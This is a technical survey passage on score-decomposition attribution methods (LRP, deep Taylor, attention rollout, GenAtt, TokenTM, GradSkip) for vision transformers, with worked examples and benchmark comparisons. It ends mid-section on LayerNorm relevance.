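# Decomposition-based attribution in vision transformers and hybrid transformer–CNN networks

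## Background: the networks and the idea of splitting a score

An image classifier outputs one raw number, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. A decomposition method splits a single logit, such as the one for "scooter", into shares that add up to it, with one share for each piece of the image or each part of the network. The shares for pieces of the image can be drawn over it as a heatmap, which shows which pieces raised the logit and which lowered it.

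Most of the groundwork dates from the mid-2010s, when convolutional networks dominated image classification. Since 2020, transformers have taken over much of this task, alone or combined with convolution, and they contain operations that the original splitting rules did not cover.

### How a vision transformer computes a score

The transformer is a design from language processing that works on a sequence of vectors, called tokens. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to images with as few changes as they could. Their vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels and a patch size of 16 × 16 give 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network multiplies each of these lists by a learned matrix $E$ and so obtains a patch token, a vector of fixed length $D$ (768 in the "Base"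 model). It puts one more learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. To every token it then adds a learned position embedding, which carries the information about where in the image a patch came from:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; \dots;\; x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

The sequence passes through a stack of blocks, 12 of them in the Base model and 32 in the largest. Each block has two halves:

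$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention, which moves information between tokens, and MLP is a two-layer perceptron, which works on each token separately. The second term in each sum is a residual connection, so the block adds its result to what came in. LN is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a token vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

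In attention, learned matrices turn every token into three shorter vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For each pair of tokens the network takes the dot product of one token's query with the other's key and divides it by $\sqrt{D_h}$, where $D_h$ is the length of these vectors. The softmax function then exponentiates the results for each query and divides them by their sum, which makes them positive weights that add up to 1. The output for a token is the average of all the values under those weights:

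$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(qk^\top/\sqrt{D_h}\right), \qquad \text{SA}(z) = Av$$

The Base model runs twelve such computations, called heads, in parallel in each block, joins their outputs and multiplies them by one more matrix. The image enters this formula twice, through the values and through the weights $A$, which makes the result hard to split.

The perceptron widens each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function called GELU, and narrows it again. GELU is a smooth variant of the older ReLU, which is $\max(0,x)$, but it lets small negative values through.

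After the last block, the network applies LayerNorm to the class token and takes the dot product of the result with each class's weight vector. Each dot product, plus a bias, is the logit for that class. This step does not use the final patch tokens, so a patch's contribution to the score must enter the class token through attention in some block.

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3, across the image and takes a weighted sum at each position, so each output depends on a small neighbourhood and a pattern gets the same response wherever it appears. A plain vision transformer has very little of this built in. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) recounts how later designs put some of it back. Hierarchical transformers such as Swin and PVT reduce the token grid in stages. Swin restricts attention to windows that shift from layer to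 layer, while PVT keeps attention global but shortens the list of keys and values. Hybrid networks combine convolutional layers with attention layers. MobileViT does this for small devices, MaxViT attends first within local blocks and then across a sparse grid, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a linear formula that needs less computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already tried a simple hybrid, feeding the output of a convolutional network into the transformer in place of raw patches. It did slightly better than the pure transformer when compute was limited, but the advantage vanished in larger models. Several of these designs need their own rules for splitting a score.

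### Three questions about one output

An attribution gives each input or internal part of a network a score for how much it contributed to one output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from explanation in general, which also includes counterfactuals and typical examples, and from causal effect, which concerns what would happen if someone intervened on an input. They also report that attribution methods agree poorly. When Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

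Some of that disagreement is unsurprising, because the methods measure different things. For example, a single unit with two inputs, $f = \max(0,\, 3x_1 - x_2)$, outputs 5 when $x = (2, 1)$.

The gradient, $(3, -1)$, measures how sensitive the output is to each input. A small increase in $x_1$ raises the output by three times that amount. Perturbation methods measure how the output changes when an input is removed. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 0, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it to 6, so the losses from removal are 5 and −1. Decomposition assigns each input a share of the output, and the shares must add up to 5. The two terms of the weighted sum, $(6, -1)$, are one possible decomposition.

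So $x_1$ scores 3 by gradient, 5 by removal and 6 by share. The removal losses sum to 4 and the gradient entries to 2, and neither sum has to equal the output. A share also does not predict the effect of removing an input. Removing $x_1$ would lower the output by 5, not 6, because the output cannot fall below zero.

Sensitivity and decomposition maps can differ greatly on real images. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares the two on a photograph that a network classified as a scooter. The gradient-based map put high values on stretches of empty street. This is correct for sensitivity, since drawing something like a motorbike there would raise the score, but the street was not what made this an image of a scooter. The decomposition map concentrated on the scooter.

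Removal has two drawbacks, though it seems the most concrete of the three. Someone must choose what replaces the missing patch, such as grey or a blur, and each removal needs a fresh run of the network. Gradients and most decompositions need only one forward and one backward pass.

### Relevance, conservation and three rules

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the most developed family of decomposition methods, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts at the output and gives the chosen logit a relevance equal to its value. It then divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, and sums the shares that each of those units receives. This repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Relevance is positive for evidence in favor of the class and negative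 for evidence against it.

If every unit passes on exactly what it received, the total stays the same all the way down:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

where $p$ runs over the pixels. This is conservation. A convenient measure of it is the conservation ratio, the summed relevance at some layer divided by the explained output, which is 1.0 when conservation is exact.

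Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints of this kind rather than by a particular algorithm. They noted that a decomposition that conserves the total need not be unique or meaningful. One of their counterexamples splits the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Applied to the unit above, it gives roughly $(4.29, 0.71)$. The total is correct, but $x_2$ is counted as supporting an output that it lowered.

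The work therefore falls to the rule that divides one unit's relevance. Consider a linear layer with inputs $a_j$, weights $w_{jk}$, biases $b_k$ and outputs $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$, and write $w^+$ for $\max(0, w)$. The epsilon rule divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution to the sum:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

with $\text{sign}(0)$ taken as 1. The z-plus rule, meant for inputs that are never negative, counts only the positive weights:

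$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{i} a_{i} w_{ik}^+}\, R_k$$

The gamma rule, a later addition from 2019, keeps both signs but enlarges the positive weights by a factor of $1 + \gamma$:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{i} a_{i} (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}\, R_k$$

(The sum in the gamma rule's denominator usually includes the bias, as an extra input with activation 1.)

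The same unit illustrates how the rules differ. It has activations $(2, 1)$, weights $(3, -1)$ and no bias, and its output and relevance are both 5. The contributions are 6 and −1. With a negligible $\varepsilon$, the epsilon rule gives $\tfrac{6}{5} \cdot 5 = 6$ and $\tfrac{-1}{5} \cdot 5 = -1$. The z-plus rule drops the negative contribution and gives $(5, 0)$. The gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ increases the first weight to 3.75, so the contributions become 7.5 and −1. These sum to 6.5, and the relevance shares are about $(5.77, -0.77)$.

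All three pairs add up to 5. So does $(10, -5)$, which the alpha-beta rule, also from the 2015 paper, produces. This rule distributes $\alpha$ times the relevance among the positive contributions and subtracts $\beta$ times the relevance among the negative ones, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Here $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a setting that Samek and colleagues recommended for its sharp heatmaps. Conservation alone cannot determine which of these answers to use. They differ on whether the second input counted against the output at all and, if so, whether by one point or five.

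Conservation also fails slightly in practice, because of $\varepsilon$ and biases. The $\varepsilon$ keeps the shares from becoming very large when the contributions sum to nearly zero. Without it, contributions of 3 and −2.99 under a relevance of 1 would receive 300 and −299. But $\varepsilon$ also removes some relevance. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the inputs in the earlier example receive $(5.88, -0.98)$, a total of 4.90 and a conservation ratio of 0.98. If we instead add a bias of 1 to the unit, its output and relevance become 6, but the inputs still receive 6 and −1, and the remaining 1 belongs to the bias. Treating the bias as an additional input whose activation is always 1 restores conservation, but then part of the score is assigned to something that is not in the image.

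At $\gamma = 0$, the gamma rule is the epsilon rule without the stabiliser, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the z-plus rule. In the example, the second input's share shrinks from −1 at $\gamma = 0$ to −0.45 at $\gamma = 1$ and −0.08 at $\gamma = 10$. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) proves in general that negative shares shrink towards zero in this way while the fractions leaving each unit still sum to 1. The choice of $\gamma$ matters a great deal on images.

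The simple formula assumes positive activations, which ReLU guarantees, but activations in a transformer can be negative. For example, an activation of −2 with a weight of −3 contributes +6, yet the formula would not boost it because the weight is negative. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives a generalised version that also accounts for the signs of the activation and the output.

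The best rule may depend on what one wants to know. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues this for geoscience, where opposing forces routinely balance, and tests the rules on Lorenz-63, a small system of chaotic equations. Boosting positive contributions distorts that balance, but it may still suit a search for what drives an extreme event such as a heatwave.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

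The early rules were largely heuristics. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to derive them from something more principled. Their starting point is the first-order Taylor expansion of a function around a root point $\tilde{x}$, a point where the function is zero:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$$

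Each term is one pixel's share of the score. Ideally, the root point is the same picture without the object and with everything else unchanged, so that the shares describe only the object. Such a point is hard to find for a whole deep network. Bach and colleagues had noted that a search close to the image can end at a point that looks identical to it, which makes the resulting map useless.

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding one unit at a time. It supposes that the relevance of unit $k$ is its ReLU activation times a constant $c_k$:

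$$R_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)\, c_k$$

Where the unit is active this function is linear, so the expansion leaves no higher-order terms, and a root is easy to find. In the worked example $c = 1$. Shrink only the input with a positive weight, and the output reaches zero at $(\tfrac13, 1)$. The Taylor terms are then $3 \cdot (2 - \tfrac13) = 5$ and $-1 \cdot (1 - 1) = 0$, which is the z-plus answer. Other ways of walking to zero give other rules:

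| Rule | Root point for the input (2, 1) | Distance from the input | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, with ε near 0 | (0, 0) | 2.24 | (6, −1) |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | (0.08, 0.23) | 2.07 | (5.77, −0.77) |
| Z-plus | (0.33, 1) | 1.67 | (5, 0) |
| w², the nearest root | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.58 | (4.5, 0.5) |

The last row gives a fourth rule, which divides relevance among the inputs in proportion to the squares of their weights. It uses the root closest to the actual input, but that root may lie outside the values that the inputs can take.

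Samek, Arras and colleagues use this picture in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* to argue against the plain epsilon rule in the lower layers of a deep network. The rule takes the origin as its root, which is far from the actual data, so the comparison is likely to bring in factors unrelated to the object. The origin is also not a root in general, as *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) points out. With the bias of 1 from before, the unit still outputs 1 when both inputs are zero.

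Montavon and colleagues proved that the z-plus rule conserves relevance and never makes it negative in a network with one layer of ReLU units, no positive biases and no negative inputs. They also trained a one-layer network with 400 hidden units to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distractor from 4 to 9, and plotted the summed pixel relevance against the output. Deep Taylor rules suited to the input conserved the total relevance. A Taylor expansion of the whole network around its nearest root lost a large fraction of it, and the squared gradient assigned a considerable amount to the empty border of the image.

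Beyond one layer, the argument is less rigorous. It requires $c_k$ to stay roughly constant as the activations change. The reason offered is that two nested sums dilute its dependence on any one activation, which is plausible but not a proof. The theory also leaves the user to choose the root point, so the question becomes what to compare the input with rather than which rule to use. That is arguably a better question, but it is still open. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a heatmap is meaningful only together with the assumptions behind it.

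### Gradient times input

The simplest decomposition multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

On a purely linear network this is the epsilon rule under another name. Let the first layer compute $h_k = \sum_i x_i w_{ik}$ and the second $f = \sum_k h_k u_k$, with no biases, and let $\varepsilon$ go to zero, assuming that no sum is exactly zero. The first backward step gives $R_k = \frac{h_k u_k}{f} \cdot f = h_k u_k$. The second gives

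$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{x_i w_{ik}}{h_k}\, h_k u_k = x_i \sum_k w_{ik} u_k = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The hidden activations $h_k$ cancel. They cancel again at every further layer, so the result holds at any depth.

For example, let $h_1 = 3x_1 - x_2$, $h_2 = x_1 + x_2$ and $f = h_1 - h_2$, again at $(2, 1)$. Then $h = (5, 3)$ and $f = 2$, and the hidden units receive 5 and −3. The first input gets $\tfrac65 \cdot 5 + \tfrac23 \cdot (-3) = 4$ and the second gets $\tfrac{-1}{5} \cdot 5 + \tfrac13 \cdot (-3) = -2$. The network simplifies to $f = 2x_1 - 2x_2$, which has gradient $(2, -2)$, so gradient times input is also $(4, -2)$. The z-plus rule gives $(2, 0)$, so it does not reduce to gradient times input even for this linear network.

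Sarpong and Commey list the same equivalence for ReLU networks without biases. A ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, and a unit that outputs zero has no relevance to pass back, so for any one image such a network behaves like a linear one. Because of this equivalence, the epsilon rule takes little compute but shares the gradient's flaws, including the noise that gradients tend to have in deep networks.

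Gradient times input can also be derived from a Taylor expansion. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that expanding a function around the input itself and assigning the rest to a bias term leaves gradient times input. The bias term is zero in a linear network without biases, but generally not in a vision transformer, because the softmax, the products inside attention and LayerNorm are nonlinear. Achtibat and colleagues identify these same operations as the ones that the standard LRP rules handle inadequately.

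## Attention maps weighted by relevance and gradients

Attribution methods can avoid decomposing the softmax and the products inside attention by starting from the attention weights. Each token's weights over all the tokens are positive and sum to one. In a plain vision transformer, the class token's row in the last block includes one weight per patch, so these weights can be shown as a heatmap without further computation. Several widely used methods start from the attention weights and differ mainly in what they multiply them by.

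### Attention rollout

The last block's weights are a poor guide on their own. By block 12 a patch token has gathered information from other patches in eleven earlier blocks, so attention to that token is not attention to one place in the image. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the inputs. Rollout averages each block's attention matrix over its heads, mixes the average $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ half and half with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results across all $L$ blocks:

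$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

Multiplying the blocks' matrices adds up the weights of all paths between two tokens, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains. In an example with a class token, two patches and two blocks, the class token's row in the second block is $(0.6, 0.1, 0.3)$ after the mixing with $I$. In the first block, the rows are $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ for the class token, $(0, 0.9, 0.1)$ for patch 1 and $(0, 0.2, 0.8)$ for patch 2. Patch 1 reaches the class token by three paths, with weights $0.6 \cdot 0.3 = 0.18$, $0.1 \cdot 0.9 = 0.09$ and $0.3 \cdot 0.2 = 0.06$, which add up to 0.33. Patch 2 gets 0.31, and the remaining 0.36 stays with the class token. Patch 1 therefore scores slightly higher than patch 2, although the class token attends three times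 as strongly to patch 2 as to patch 1 in the last block.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout only on text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, and compared each word's score with the effect of blanking that word out. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with input gradients instead, the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They advised caution because the method relies on many simplifying assumptions.

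Attention rollout uses only the attention matrices, and the class weights are applied after the last block, so an image's map for "cat" is identical to its map for "dog". An attention weight sets how much of a value vector is passed on, but not what the vector contains, so a value with a high weight may still be close to zero or may lower the logit. Rollout also leaves out the perceptrons, which hold about two thirds of each block's weights.

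*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout as the closest readout of how the network routes information, because it comes from the same forward pass as the prediction and needs no gradient. That seems right about routing, but how much of a token passes through the network differs from how much the token adds to a score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes rollout as empirically motivated but not theoretically justified.

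### Adding relevance and gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made the map depend on the class. Their method, which later papers call Transformer Attribution, runs LRP and backpropagation through the network and combines the resulting relevance scores and gradients at each attention matrix.

The LRP pass starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, rather than with the logit. In linear layers it uses a variant of the z-plus rule. Because GELU can output negative values, this variant keeps every positive product of activation and weight, including those where both factors are negative.

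Residual additions and the matrix products in attention need separate treatment because both of their operands depend on the image. Dividing relevance in proportion to contributions gives each operand of a product the full amount, which doubles the total. In an addition the total is correct, but operands that nearly cancel receive very large shares, as under the epsilon rule without its stabiliser. With operands of 1000 and −999, a relevance of 1 becomes shares of 1000 and −999. To restore conservation, Chefer and colleagues rescale the two operands' totals in proportion to their absolute size, so that they add up to the incoming relevance. Each operand in this example then receives about 0.5, so the rescaling also turns the negative share into a positive one.

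At the end of the pass, every entry of every head's attention matrix $A^{(b)}$ in block $b$ has a relevance $R^{(b)}$. Backpropagation supplies the gradient $\nabla A^{(b)}$ of the class score with respect to the same entry. The method multiplies the two entry by entry ($\odot$), sets negative results to zero, averages over the heads ($\mathbb{E}_h$), adds the identity for the residual connection, and multiplies across the $B$ blocks as rollout does:

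$$\tilde A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^+\right], \qquad C = \tilde A^{(B)} \cdots \tilde A^{(1)}$$

The map is the class token's row of $C$ without the class token's own entry. For a 224 × 224 image, the method arranges the remaining 196 entries in a 14 × 14 grid and interpolates the grid to the size of the image.

Three months later the same group dropped LRP. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, put the attention weight itself in place of its relevance:

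$$\tilde A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot A^{(b)}\right)^+\right]$$

The simplified method is also meant for object detectors and for networks that combine images with text. LRP requires a custom implementation of every layer in such a network, while this method needs only a few hooks in the attention modules. Other papers call the method GenAtt, GAE or gradient attention rollout.

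A single head in the last block is enough to compare the methods. Let the class token attend to two patches with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and let their values add −2 and 8 to the "cat" logit per unit of attention. The logit is then $0.6 \cdot (-2) + 0.4 \cdot 8 = 2$. Its gradient with respect to the two weights is $(-2, 8)$, which includes the information about values that rollout omits. LRP starts with a relevance of 1 and splits it equally between the weights and the values, so the two weights receive −0.3 and 0.8.

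| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Contribution to the logit | −1.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| GenAtt | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

For a class to which the same values are worth 4 and −1 points, GenAtt gives $(2.4, 0)$, while the attention weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Transformer Attribution also changes with the class, but it gives patch 1 a positive score for "cat" even though the patch lowered that logit, because the patch's gradient and relevance are both negative and their product is positive. Achtibat and colleagues describe the result as an approximation of the mean squared relevance, which differs from relevance as defined in LRP.

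### The original results

Both papers tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with the Base-size vision transformer. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. Accuracy should drop sharply when the most relevant pixels are masked first and stay high when the least relevant are masked first. The 2020 paper also thresholded the maps and compared them with object outlines on 4,276 images, using mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area. One baseline was Grad-CAM, a method from convolutional networks that weights feature maps by their gradients.

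| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-block attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| GenAtt | 17.32 | 54.61 | – |

When Chefer and colleagues explained the true class instead of the predicted one, Transformer Attribution's score in the first column improved to 16.04, which is some evidence that its maps are class-specific. They also tried using only the last block and got 18.01, so most of the gain came from weighting the attention matrix. Multiplying across blocks added about one point.

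Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP was unnecessary because the last two rows are nearly tied. The conclusion is reasonable for this procedure, but the near tie is weak evidence about LRP in general, since both methods discard the negative part and then multiply what remains.

GenAtt's advantage has held up on the original architecture but not on all of its successors. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) measured how much accuracy a model lost as they removed the parts rated most important first, so higher scores are better. On the Base model, GenAtt scored 58.2, ahead of every other unmodified method they tried, including recent versions of LRP. Rollout scored 35.4 and last-block attention 44.6, which reverses their 2020 ranking. On EVA2-S, a newer transformer, GenAtt scored 40.7 and last-block attention 50.8. They could not apply these methods to SigLIP, which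 has no class token. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 architectures and found no earlier attribution method reliable on every family of vision transformer.

### Why these maps are not decompositions

The sum of a GenAtt or Transformer Attribution map has no fixed relation to the logit. The LRP pass inside Transformer Attribution conserves its starting value of 1, but multiplying by the gradient breaks this conservation. Each block also adds non-negative amounts to the entries of $C$, so they never decrease. Mehri and colleagues left rollout out of their test of whether attributions add up to the output because they considered its incompleteness evident. A user can rank patches with these maps, but can't conclude from them that one patch contributed, for example, three of the logit's eight points.

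The map also omits evidence against the class, so if a dog in the picture lowers the "cat" logit, its patches may look the same as a blank wall. Negative scores are clipped to zero in each head before the heads are averaged, so a patch that adds 3 through one head and subtracts 3 through another gets an average score of 1.5 across the two, even though it has no net effect.

The maps are also coarse because they have only one value per patch. Achtibat and colleagues note that this produces checkerboard artifacts, and that these methods stop at the softmax outputs and therefore cannot assign relevance to neurons elsewhere in the network.

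None of this necessarily lowers a method's score in a deletion test, which uses only the order of the patches. The methods also take much less computation than repeated masking. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports 378 billion floating-point operations (GFLOPs) for one Transformer Attribution map on the Base model, and about 141,000 GFLOPs for RISE, which averages the network's output over many random masks. GenAtt needs one forward and one backward pass and no LRP.

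### TokenTM: how the tokens change

Later work has mostly kept the chain of matrices and changed the weights in it. GMAR, for example, weights each head by the size of its gradient before rollout. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) criticizes methods that combine attention and gradients for often using gradients only to reweight whole heads, not to direct how relevance passes between tokens. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) extends gradient-weighted propagation beyond classifiers to robot-control models, which run their attention layers repeatedly to produce one output.

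TokenTM addresses the missing values and perceptrons directly. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, start from the fact that a head does not add the original token $E_j$ to its output. It adds a transformed token $\tilde E_j$, which is $E_j$ multiplied by the value and output matrices. A large attention weight on a token that the head has shrunk to almost nothing contributes almost nothing. TokenTM therefore multiplies each attention weight by

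$$w_j = \frac{\lVert \tilde E_j \rVert}{\lVert E_j \rVert} \cdot \frac{\exp(\cos(E_j, \tilde E_j))}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(E_k, \tilde E_k))}$$

The first factor measures how much the transformation lengthened the token, and the second measures how well it preserved the token's direction. The rest follows GenAtt, except that the chain starts from the lengths of the input tokens instead of the identity matrix. Each perceptron also gets its own matrix, $I + \text{diag}(w)$, as if it were an attention layer in which every token attends only to itself.

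The perceptrons probably have little influence in practice. The direction factors sum to 1 over 197 tokens, so they average about 0.005, and a perceptron barely changes a token's score unless its output is many times longer than its input.

On DeiT, a variant of the vision transformer, Wu and colleagues' TokenTM raised the segmentation mIoU from GenAtt's 61.56 to 64.22, but the area under the deletion curve on ImageNet hardly changed, from 15.88 to 15.75. In their ablation on the Base model, chaining gradient-weighted attention across layers raised the mIoU from 33.42 to 58.34, and adding both the length and direction factors raised it to 60.29. In tests by Mehri and colleagues, TokenTM scored slightly below GenAtt on the Base model (56.8 against 58.2) and slightly above it on average over six larger or newer models (49.8 against 48.7). The criticism of earlier methods that motivates TokenTM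 is convincing, but its corrections have brought little improvement in deletion tests.

### GradSkip: which heads, and how much goes around them

Rollout, GenAtt and TokenTM average over heads and add the identity matrix with a fixed weight. GradSkip (Buratti et al., July 2026) replaces both the average and the fixed weight with quantities computed from the input.

The method runs one forward and one backward pass and rescales the gradients so that their overall size is the same in every layer. It then gives each patch token in the last layer a starting relevance proportional to the absolute size of its activations times their gradients, scaled so that the relevances sum to 1.

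Each head receives two scores. The first is the sum of its attention weights, each multiplied by the size of the gradient at the attended token. GradSkip sets this score to zero for any head below a quarter of the layer's maximum. The second is the Gini coefficient of the head's attention weights, which is 0 when the head spreads its attention evenly and close to 1 when a few entries take nearly all of it. After normalisation, a head's weight is the average of the two scores. Buratti and colleagues tested whether heads with concentrated attention give more faithful attributions. Using only the most concentrated quarter of the heads raised their faithfulness score by 0.26 on average compared with using all heads, while using the least concentrated quarter lowered it by 0.09.

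GradSkip then combines the weighted heads into one matrix, multiplies each entry by the length of the attended token, and scales every row to sum to 1. (The published formula also has a gradient factor for the attending token, but that factor is constant along a row and cancels.) With $W^l$ for this matrix, relevance moves back one layer by

$$R^{l-1} = \beta^l\, (W^l)^\top R^l + (1 - \beta^l)\, R^l, \qquad \beta^l = \frac{\sum |\nabla O^l \odot O^l|}{\sum |\nabla O^l \odot O^l| + \sum |\nabla O^l \odot O^{l-1}|}$$

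where $O^l$ is the block's output and the sums run over all patch tokens and their entries. Suppose two patches hold relevance $(0.8, 0.2)$, patch 1 attends equally to both, and patch 2 attends only to itself. The attention path alone would give $(0.4, 0.6)$. With $\beta = 0.5$ the result is $(0.6, 0.4)$, and with $\beta = 0.25$ it is $(0.7, 0.3)$.

Buratti and colleagues intend blocks that act mostly as an identity to send most of their relevance along the residual path. The formula does not quite do this, because if a block changes nothing, then $O^l = O^{l-1}$ and $\beta$ is one half.

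Relevance in GradSkip adds up to the same total at every layer. But that total is 1, not the logit, and no share is negative, so GradSkip does not decompose the score.

On 5,000 ImageNet validation images, Buratti and colleagues subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under an insertion curve, which they computed by adding the most relevant pixels first. They also checked how often a map's highest point fell on the object (the pointing game). For segmentation, they explained SegFormer, a transformer without a class token, on the ADE20K dataset. The strongest competing method was MUTEX, which builds masks from the attention matrices and tests them on the network.

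| Method | ImageNet, insertion minus deletion | ImageNet, pointing game | ImageNet, GFLOPs per map | ADE20K, pixel accuracy | ADE20K, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.868 | 69 | 0.815 | 0.371 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.861 | 1,003 | 0.768 | 0.241 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.29 | 0.768 | 378 | 0.512 | 0.147 |
| RISE | 0.30 | 0.753 | 140,927 | 0.527 | 0.121 |

The ImageNet columns are for the Base model, with removed pixels replaced by the mean colour. GradSkip only narrowly outperforms MUTEX in these columns, and on DeiT it scored slightly lower in the pointing game (0.831 against 0.837). Its gains are larger in compute, where it uses a fourteenth of MUTEX's operations, and in segmentation, where a map takes 29 GFLOPs.

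The ImageNet results call for some caution because Buratti and colleagues chose the head threshold and the equal weighting of the two head scores using the same measures they report. Without the threshold, the 0.45 drops to 0.37. The lead did carry over to BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, where GradSkip scored 0.49 and MUTEX 0.46. The comparison leaves out GenAtt and TokenTM, the methods most closely related to GradSkip, so how much GradSkip improves on them is unknown.

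GradSkip also discards the class token. This suits SegFormer but is awkward for a plain vision transformer, where the logit depends only on the last block's class token. The gradient at that block's patch outputs is therefore zero, so the starting relevance has to come from earlier in the network. Buratti and colleagues acknowledge that discarding the class token may lose useful information about the class.

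## Relevance rules inside a transformer block

A method that splits the class logit itself, unlike GenAtt and GradSkip, needs a rule for every operation in a block. The standard LRP rules cover the linear layers, but not the product of attention weights and values, the softmax, LayerNorm or GELU. Two sets of rules in common use for these operations are CP-LRP (2022), which holds the attention weights fixed, and AttnLRP (2024), which passes relevance through them. Both start from gradient times input and replace it where it fails.

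### Where gradient times input fails

The shares that gradient times input gives to the inputs of a function add up to the rate at which the output grows as all the inputs grow in proportion:

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \left.\frac{d}{dt} f(tx)\right|_{t=1}$$

In a linear function without a bias, the output doubles when the inputs double, and the shares add up to the output. Doubling both factors of a product quadruples it, and the shares add up to twice the output. For example, 3 times 2 is 6, and each factor's share is the full 6, for a total of 12. Attention contains two such products, because queries, keys and values all depend on the image: the dot product of a query with a key, and the product of the attention weights with the values.

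LayerNorm has the opposite problem. It turns $x = (3, 1)$, which has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, into $(1, -1)$. It also turns $(6, 2)$ and $(300, 100)$ into $(1, -1)$. Since scaling the input leaves the output unchanged, the shares add up to zero whatever the output was. In practice LayerNorm adds a small constant $\eta$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and this lets a trace of relevance through. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how much:

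$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\eta}{\eta + \text{Var}[x]} \sum_i R(y_i)$$

Suppose the rest of the network computes $f = 3y_1 + y_2$ from the normalised values $y = (1, -1)$, so that $f = 2$. With $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the two inputs receive relevances of 0.000003 and −0.000001.

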